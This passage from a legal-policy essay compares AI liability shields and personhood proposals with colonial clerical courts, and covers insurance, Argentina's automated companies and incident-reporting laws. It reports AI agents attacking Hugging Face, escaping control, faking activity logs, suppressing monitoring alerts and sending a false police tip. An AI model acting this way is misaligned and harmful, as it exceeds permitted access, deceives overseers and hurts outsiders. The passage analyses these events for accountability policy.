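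The third premise is more open to dispute. A company can't feel a fine either, but the fine reduces what its shareholders own and may lead to its managers losing their jobs. A fine on an AI system affects nobody in this way once the deployer has paid into the fund and written the money off, though higher insurance premiums might make the deployer take notice. Salib and Goldstein would reply that a system with its own goals and property would have something to lose. If they are right, penalties could deter such a system directly. But a legislator would need good evidence that the system cared about its balance before relying on this to protect strangers.

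### Insurance, capital and the developer's own liability

Compulsory insurance and minimum capital address the second premise, since they stop owners from leaving a system with almost nothing to pay damages. How much they help depends on the minimum. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi had run over a pedestrian. The company that owned it had two cabs and carried the legally required $10,000 of insurance on each. William Carlton was a shareholder in ten such companies. New York's highest court held that thin insurance alone did not make him personally liable, and that the legislature should raise the minimum if it was too low.

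AI agents would make Carlton's arrangement much easier to copy. He had to form a company for every two cabs, but a firm can start a thousand copies of an agent in minutes. The attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents. If each agent had its own fund, an operator could divide one dangerous job among many agents that each had too little money to pay for the harm. If all copies of a model shared a fund, one incident could empty it for everybody else. LawAI mentions that courts may need rules for when several instances of a model count as one actor. Any scheme of separate assets would need those rules before anyone could decide how much money was enough.

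Insurance has an advantage over a cash deposit because insurers can demand precautions and charge more for risky uses. But they might exclude the losses that matter most, as private insurers once did with reactor accidents.

A better reply is to keep the developer and deployer liable as well, which removes the fourth premise. Ramos-Zaga gives this reply to the charge that owners would hide behind the agent. He says the operator stays liable for what the fund can't cover, and directly liable for failing to use available safeguards. He also expects the cost of the fund and insurance to discourage operators from giving agents more access than a task needs.

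But if the companies remain fully liable, the agent's legal status seems to add little. Drivers in most countries must carry insurance, and a person they injure can often claim directly from the insurer, without the car being a legal person. A legislature could require the same insurance of companies that deploy agents. It could also create a separate fund for each agent under ordinary trust law, with the human representative as trustee. The status would matter more if the owner were unknown or had vanished, but then nobody would have paid into the fund unless the law had blocked the agent from running until somebody did.

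### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, sees the liability shield as an advantage. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* describes an article that he and his deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, published in the Financial Times on 4 June 2026. They proposed a "non-human corporation" that would be run by AI agents or robots and could have no human shareholders. Milei argued that such companies could not exist without limited liability, because AI systems would use their own judgement in unpredictable surroundings. He compared the idea to the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602.

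Argentine law does not currently provide for a company without people behind it, as the business newspaper El Cronista explained before the government sent its bill to Congress. The law firm Marval's summary, *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, says the bill would let companies with no employees operate through AI agents if their names include the word "Automated". The company would remain the legal person, and the AI agents running it would gain no new status. An injured person would sue the company and collect from its assets.

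According to an opinion column in the Buenos Aires Times (2026), the historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that AI executives would have no criminal responsibility under the plan, so they could ruin a company or dismiss staff unjustly without consequences. The president's office replied in a communiqué on 18 June, *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Presidencia de la Nación, 2026), that Harari's book *Sapiens* praises the limited liability company as one of humanity's most ingenious inventions. This does not answer his objection, because limited liability protects shareholders' savings but developed alongside directors whom a court could imprison for fraud.

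The government defended the plan in the Senate on 24 June, when Sturzenegger said there was no reason to think these companies would be less safe than others (Ybarra, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*, 2026). By August it was backing down. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reports that Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party in the Senate, announced that automated companies would need a responsible person. She wanted someone to be held responsible if one of them caused a disaster. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reports that the government decided to change the bill after criticism. The wording was still under discussion, and the Senate was not due to vote before the second week of September.

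Accounts differ on whether the original bill required a human to answer for a company's debts. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) reported in July that it already did, while iProfesional says it did not. They probably differ because the bill's chapter on decentralized autonomous organizations, which run on blockchain software, called for human administrators, but its provision on automated companies did not.

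Bullrich's amendment also leaves a gap. The responsible party could be a human or a legal person, and she spoke of putting at least one legal person with the right expertise on the company's board. A second company that claims the right expertise but has no money might therefore satisfy the rule. A rival bill on the lower house's website, the Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, has "human responsibility" in its title and also covers automated companies. Under either bill, a victim would want to know what the responsible person owns and whether that person is liable for the company's debts or only for their own mistakes.

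### Laws against AI personhood

Several American states have ruled out personhood for AI, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Legislators seem to have been less worried about liability than about campaigns elsewhere that had been winning legal rights for rivers and lakes, and they added AI to the things they wanted to exclude. The Idaho law also covers animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", and Utah's list includes bodies of water, plants, weather and astronomical objects.

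These laws prevent a court or agency from declaring an AI system a person, but they do not establish who pays when a system does damage. They also do not clearly rule out the more limited proposals. A compulsory fund managed by a human trustee would not require the agent to be a person. LawAI's proposed legal actors would have duties but no rights, so whether a ban covered them would depend on how the state defined personhood.

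Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, goes further. It would deny AI systems personhood, bar them from owning property or serving as company directors, and address the shield directly by holding owners and users responsible for the harm that systems cause. An Argentine automated company would be unlawful under these rules. A victim would know whom to sue, but she might still have to prove what the system did and why.

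### How far this resembles a fuero

Under the fuero, a priest was still a person the authorities could punish, as Fray Pablo's banishment shows. He also belonged to a body with its own judges, money and influence at court, which defended him partly to defend itself. An AI system has no such body and no colleagues to judge it. It belongs to a firm that can alter or delete it. In this respect it is more like the captain's cook, who came under the military judges because he worked for the captain, although a judge could jail the cook and cannot jail an AI system.

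Any privilege would therefore belong to the firm. A law that made the system liable and released its owner would protect the owner as the fuero protected the priest, and arguably better, since the priest still answered to a bishop. LawAI's proposal would do the opposite, because it makes the agent's wrong a reason for the deployer to pay.

A separate court for AI systems could decide little that an ordinary court could not decide in a suit against the firm. A jury hearing the patient's claim against the practice could determine whether the agent had broken a duty. An ordinary judge could divide a fund among several claimants, as judges do in bankruptcies. If a system ought to be shut down or retrained, a court has to order the firm to do it, because only the firm can. California is already asking an ordinary court to change how OpenAI works.

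A suit between the patient and the firm would not settle disputes between the system and the firm that owns it. A system with full personhood might argue that it had only followed the firm's instructions, or that deletion was too harsh a penalty. These questions arise only if the law recognizes that a system has interests of its own, which neither LawAI nor Ramos-Zaga asks it to do. Somebody would also have to choose and pay the system's lawyer, and the firm would be a bad choice for that role if the defence was that the firm had ordered the break-in. The hearing might produce useful evidence for the patient, but it would not give her any money.

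English law once held objects responsible for deaths. If a cart or a beam killed somebody, it became a *deodand*, and its owner had to forfeit it to the Crown, usually by paying a value that the coroner's jury set. The owner lost at most the object's value, and the victim's family had no right to the payment. In the 1830s and 1840s juries began putting large values on locomotives, and the railway companies objected. In 1846 Parliament abolished the deodand and let families sue whoever had wrongfully caused a death. Families could now recover money from the company itself, but they usually had to prove that it had been careless, which a jury had not needed to find to impose a deodand.

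## What accountability is lost, and whether the precedent applies to AI

Abolishing the deodand helped the families of people killed by trains in one way and hurt them in another. Many carve-outs have similarly mixed effects, so comparing them requires looking separately at each thing an injured person can gain or lose.

### Five things an ordinary court can supply

An ordinary court can supply five things that make people answerable to outsiders. The victim can start the case without permission from the accused or his superiors. The judge is independent of the accused. The facts become public. The sanction is large enough to make others take more care. If the accused claims a special status, an outsider decides whether the case falls within that privilege.

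A carve-out can remove one part of accountability and leave the rest. Under Spain's Concordat of 1953, a priest still faced an ordinary judge, but his bishop could stop the case from starting and the court had to avoid publicity. An English thief who claimed benefit of clergy went through a public trial before a royal judge, but his only punishment was a brand on the thumb. Under the RISE Act, a patient could still sue the developer before an independent judge, but the judge would have to reject her claim if the developer had met the bill's conditions.

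Ordinary courts often fail to provide all five. Most American lawsuits settle, often on confidential terms, so the public may never learn what happened. The dental patient is free to sue, but that does little for her if no lawyer will take her case.

Sanctions can also be too small. In its suit over the Hugging Face attack, California wants $2,500 for each proven violation by each of the two defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI has admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times. If a judge counted 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be far larger if the judge counted every customer misled by a safety promise, and the state also wants any profits from the practices it objects to.

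### What AI companies had to report in 2026

Victims can't use a court if they never learn what happened, and in 2026 victims of AI incidents depended heavily on what companies chose to tell them. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no broad American duty to disclose dangerous behaviour by a model. Public companies must report cybersecurity incidents that are material to investors, and every state requires notice when certain kinds of personal data leak. But a company that sees something alarming in a test may not have to tell anyone if no data leaks and investors aren't affected.

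California's main AI safety law is SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in 2025. A year earlier he had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened SB 53. Singer and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe the law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check the companies' claims.

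In the Hugging Face case the law did not require a report. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains how that could be. The law lists four kinds of reportable incident, and three of them require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only outside a test designed to provoke the deception, and only if the incident shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

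In July nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether its agents had deceived the company. Outside investigators reported in late August that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, but by then Snow had given the state's answer. Arnold and Llerena object that a report is supposed to produce such facts, so a law should not require anyone to know them first. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but outside audits might well have revealed the weak test environment earlier.

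New York and Illinois have adopted essentially the same definition in laws that take effect at the start of 2027. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met it. Under the 1795 rule in New Spain, church and royal judges at least had to classify a crime together. Under the state laws, the developer alone first decides whether an incident meets the definition, and officials may never hear about incidents it doesn't report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

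OpenAI has since asked California to widen the law. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company would define a serious incident as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack would qualify, since the agents reached five customer datasets. The false murder tip that Anthropic's agent sent to the Philadelphia police probably would not, because sending a tip doesn't require getting past security controls. A definition that a developer proposes is likely to fit the incidents it already expects to disclose, although companies often have the best technical knowledge of what can go wrong, and legislators can reject OpenAI's wording.

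A report that does reach the state may tell a victim very little. Arnold and Llerena found that existing laws require reports to include little more than a date and a brief summary. The official digest of the California Legislature's *SB 53* also indicates that the law limits public access to some government records. Cal OES, the state's emergency office, argues in *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* that voluntary reporting is too inconsistent to protect the public.

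Companies have also been slow to tell the people affected. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies, and did so when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment. In the Philadelphia case, most of the delay came before Anthropic noticed the tip. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model sent the tip in July, Anthropic noticed it in late September, and the police heard in early October. A deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident would not have shortened the first two months of that delay.

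Some incidents may leave no reliable record. Boone reports that, according to Bonta, OpenAI had found that its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. GovAI therefore recommends specifying which data developers must preserve and finding more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator. The dental patient would need both the data and the tracing to prove which company's model had entered her account.

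Nobody outside the companies knows how many incidents there have been. California says that OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control but publicly disclosed only 27. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that in May the research organisation METR documented 44 incidents of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions, using information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The two counts use different definitions, and many of the incidents may have harmed nobody. Even so, the gap between 80 and 27 suggests that voluntary disclosure leaves out many incidents.

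OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the Hugging Face attack. Mission Local reports that their inquiry covered only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well the company had responded. A court hearing a negligence claim would want to know both. Arnold and Llerena point out that companies that volunteer information invite more scrutiny than those that stay silent, which is a reason not to be too hard on OpenAI.

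An outsider with legal powers can ask for more information. California Attorney General Bonta did so when he served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September, which he announced in the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). But he alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If the case reaches trial, a judge can rule on the alleged refusal.

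Europe already has an official body that can challenge a company's account. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack, and the Office found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers. The limits of the reporting duty are disputed in Europe too. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the attack was reportable but that future ones may not be, while Fischer and Presta think it unclear whether OpenAI had to report even this one. GovAI says that European law doesn't require an independent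 outside investigation.

In October three US federal agencies began to fill the gap with voluntary guidance on handling an AI agent that takes significant actions without instruction and against its operator's controls, whether or not those actions affect anyone outside the company. Hoefer notes that the guidance also covers near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) likewise treats near misses as incidents, and lists estimating risks for insurance among the uses of incident reports. An insurer asked to cover AI agents would need that information. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan have introduced the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on independent evaluation and reporting, which *Congress moves at tech pace* dates to 23 July.

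Better reports could also help victims in court, which may make companies less candid. Hoefer warns that an account of what engineers knew, and when, could be as useful to a plaintiff as to a safety researcher. GovAI proposes piloting safe harbors for early reporting and requiring independent investigations of serious incidents. The safe harbors and investigations could work together if the safe harbors reduced regulators' penalties but did not affect victims' claims.

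### A worked example

Publicity and penalties both affect how much a developer spends on safety. Suppose a developer plans to release an AI agent that has a 50 per cent chance of causing $40 million of harm to outsiders. A safeguard costing $6 million would cut the chance to 25 per cent. It would prevent $10 million of harm on average, so it is worth buying from society's point of view. Whether the developer also gains depends on the liability rule.

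| Rule | What the developer pays, on average, if the harm happens | What the safeguard is worth to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $40 million | $10 million |
| Negligence, with a 30 per cent chance of proof | $12 million | $3 million |
| A shield that fails 5 per cent of the time | $2 million | $0.5 million |
| Only an AI entity with $5 million in assets is liable | $5 million | $1.25 million |
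| A fund paid for by a flat levy | Nothing beyond the levy | Nothing |

Each figure in the last column is a quarter of the one beside it, because the safeguard lowers the chance of harm by 25 percentage points. Only strict liability makes the safeguard worth more than its price. In general, the developer buys the safeguard only if it expects to bear more than 60 per cent of the harm.

The numbers are invented, and the developer is simpler than a real one. It knows the odds, has enough money to pay damages, and cares only about its expected costs. It pays no legal fees and doesn't worry about regulators, customers or its reputation. The entity's owner loses the $5 million only if the harm happens. The result changes most if the developer can't pay in full. If it had only $20 million, the safeguard would save it at most $5 million, so even strict liability would not persuade it to spend $6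 million.

The negligence figure is based on the assumption that the victim has the same 30 per cent chance of winning whether or not the developer buys the safeguard. That is reasonable for a precaution a court can hardly assess, such as six more months of research. But many safeguards are visible, and buying one may be a complete defence. In that case a developer without the safeguard expects to pay $6 million in damages (30 per cent of $20 million) and a developer with it pays none, so the safeguard saves exactly what it costs.

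Negligence works much better if proof is certain. The court finds the developer careless for skipping a safeguard that costs less than the harm it would have prevented. Skipping the safeguard now costs the developer $20 million on average, and buying it removes the liability entirely, so the developer buys it. But because the developer was careful, victims of the harm that still happens receive nothing, whereas strict liability would compensate them.

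The effect of a shield depends on the chance of proof. If that chance is 30 per cent whether or not the developer adopts the $6 million safeguard, the developer skips it with or without a shield. The shield changes the developer's decision only for precautions costing between $0.5 million and $3 million. If proof were certain, negligence liability would lead the developer to adopt the $6 million safeguard, but with a shield the developer would skip it. A shield therefore does the most damage where ordinary liability is working well, and better incident records would increase the harm it does to the public.

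A well-financed fund might pay victims the whole $40 million, but under a flat levy the developer would pay the same amount however risky its agent was.

### The argument from precedent

The example shows how a liability rule can weaken deterrence, but it involves no separate court and needs no support from history. The fueros are relevant through a different argument:

1. Privileged courts held their members less accountable to outsiders than ordinary courts would have.
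2. They did so because the judges came from the accused's own body, that body controlled the boundary of the privilege, and outsiders had no appeal elsewhere.
3. Some AI proposals share these features.
4. Those proposals therefore risk the same loss of accountability.

The conclusion is only about a risk, so an AI proposal doesn't have to resemble a bishop's court in every respect for the comparison to apply. But the historical account must still be correct about what happened and why.

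### How much less accountable clergy and soldiers were

Much of the evidence against the old courts comes from their opponents, including the royal lawyers' file of scandals in Mexico City. A defender of the fuero could accept every case in the file and still say that most priests who committed crimes were punished.

The ordinary courts were also a poor standard of justice, as the public flogging of the militiaman Pedro Alcántar showed. A defendant could avoid such treatment without avoiding responsibility. But royal judges were not always severe. Madigan found that they regularly replaced death sentences with lesser punishments. The evidence that priests and soldiers escaped the penalties everyone else suffered is therefore fairly weak.

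The narrower claim about outsiders has better support. A bishop might punish a priest harshly, but a victim's family could not take the case to a judge outside the Church unless church authorities cooperated. The Miranda case took six years to produce a ruling on who could hear it. Bishop Biempica denied that priests went unpunished but defended the Church's control over their cases. Modern Mexican figures suggest the same problem with soldiers. Military prosecutors won very few convictions for abuses of civilians, although most investigations by civilian authorities also ended without a conviction.

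Some people had good reason to want less accountability to outsiders. Free Black militiamen in New Spain could expect less prejudice from a military lawyer, and Spanish bishops protected priests accused of crimes for their articles and lectures. An AI developer might likewise say that it needs protection from juries who judge new technology with hindsight. But unlike Alcántar, a large developer can hire experts, appeal and ask a judge to reduce an excessive award.

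### What made the old courts unaccountable

The claim that outsiders had no appeal is wrong for the clergy. The recurso de fuerza took disputes to royal judges, although the judges rejected the prosecutors' appeals in all three Puebla cases. Access to a royal judge did not guarantee that the outsider would win, or win quickly. A better argument is that outsiders often lacked an effective appeal, though that is harder to measure.

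There is stronger evidence that control of the boundary between courts matters, since church authorities could keep a case by refusing to call the crime "atrocious". But the boundary can also fail when the clergy don't control it. In England, judges who disliked hanging thieves let defendants who read badly pass the literacy test for benefit of clergy. Those judges did not belong to a clerical body, so their leniency can't be blamed on clergy judging their colleagues.

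The General Indian Court, whose judge came from outside the group it protected, suggests that a separate court is not harmful in itself. Whether it does harm depends heavily on who appoints the judge and whom the court is meant to help.

The history also points to control of the evidence, a cause missing from the argument. The Mexican army kept control of witnesses and records after soldiers' trials moved to civilian courts. American bishops often told nobody outside the Church about accusations of sexual abuse. Most of those cases never reached any judge, so a different judge could not have solved the problem.

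Historians cannot say how much each cause contributed, because the old courts differed in period, subject and punishment as well as in who judged, and several causes usually appeared together. The history therefore supports a warning about particular combinations of features better than a prediction about any one of them.

### Sorting the AI proposals

Unlike the fuero, most American AI bills leave cases with ordinary judges and change the liability rule, though they may still leave an injured person with less. The table orders the main proposals by how many of the argument's three features they share (judges from the same body, control of the boundary, and no effective outside appeal). It includes two institutions that nobody has fully proposed for AI, because officials or scholars have suggested parts of them as models.

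| Proposal | Features shared | Why | What an injured person could recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry regulator with FINRA's style of arbitration | Up to three | The industry body runs the arbitration, contracts send cases there, and courts review awards on narrow grounds | Whatever the arbitrators award |
| Ball's private contracts for AI agents | Up to two | The companies write the terms and may choose the tribunal | The amount in the contract |
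| SB 813, first version | Up to two | Certifiers competing for developers' fees decide who has the defence, and a court could do little about a bad certificate | Nothing from a certified developer, unless its misconduct was intentional |
| Fund run like the countermeasures program | One | No court can review a decision | Limited payments, if officials accept the claim |
| RISE Act | One, in part | Developers' own practices help set the standard for a model card | Nothing from a protected developer, but damages from a careless professional |
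| Illinois SB 3444 | None | An ordinary court applies a threshold fixed by law | Nothing for a disaster, unless the developer was reckless or acted intentionally |
| AI entity liable and its owner released | None | An ordinary court can hear the case | The entity's assets |
| SB 813 as signed, and the House draft | None | Ordinary courts and ordinary claims remain | Damages if she proves her case |
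| CLAIM Act | None | An ordinary court applies strict liability | Damages without proof of carelessness |

The proposals with none of the features include the one most generous to victims and two of the least generous, so the number of shared features does not reliably show how much a victim would lose. The Illinois bill could leave the victims of a disaster worse off than the fuero would have, because a bishop's court could at least punish the priest, while under the bill no court could make a developer pay for being only careless. A critic of the bill would do better to cite the worked example or the medical device cases than the clergy of New Spain.

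The old courts are a closer guide to proposals near the top of the table. If AI companies set up a body to write safety standards, decided which complaints it could hear and required customers to use its arbitrators, outsiders would face a problem similar to the one Bishop Biempica's opponents faced. The resemblance would be much weaker if the arbitrators had no ties to the industry and people could properly appeal to the courts, or if those who never signed a contract remained free to sue.

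Control of the evidence affects proposals throughout the table. The White House accord doesn't take cases away from judges, but a judge may never learn what a company's auditor found. Even the CLAIM Act, which would spare the dental patient from proving carelessness, would not help her if she couldn't find out whose agent had entered her account.

### Whether the same loss would follow

Even an AI body with all the old features might behave differently from a church or an army. AI companies compete with one another, and a company may be glad to see a rival exposed. Their customers can leave and their investors can sell, whereas a parishioner in Puebla had no other Church to join. These pressures could make an industry tribunal stricter than a bishop's court, but they work best when customers and investors know what has happened. Hugging Face was able to make the July attack public, five days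 before OpenAI acknowledged its part, because its own engineers had detected the intrusion. A dental patient has no engineers to detect what went wrong.

The companies also share some interests. None of them wants a standard of care it can't meet, and all may prefer a narrow definition of a reportable incident. Unlike nuclear operators, they don't have to help pay for one another's accidents, so they have less reason to want a strict industry body.

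The harms also differ. The worst cases under the fuero were deliberate killings, and the dispute was about punishment, whereas most AI cases will be about accidents and money. An insurer can pay a developer's damages but could not serve a friar's sentence, so a separate system for AI claims can compensate people in ways that a church court could not. That is a good reason to judge compensation schemes on their own record. The American vaccine program, for example, has compensated many people who would have struggled to prove a case against a manufacturer.

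The most practical objection is that ordinary liability already leaves many victims unpaid. In the worked example, a victim has a 30 per cent chance of proving negligence and otherwise gets nothing. Removing her right to sue would therefore take away much less than the word "accountability" suggests, and some replacements would be better. A fund that paid every victim in full and recovered 70 per cent of the cost from the developer would make the safeguard worth $7 million, enough to justify its price. The fund would pay more victims and prevent more harm than this negligence rule. But someone independent, with access to the developer's logs, would have to decide which harms qualified and whose model had caused them.
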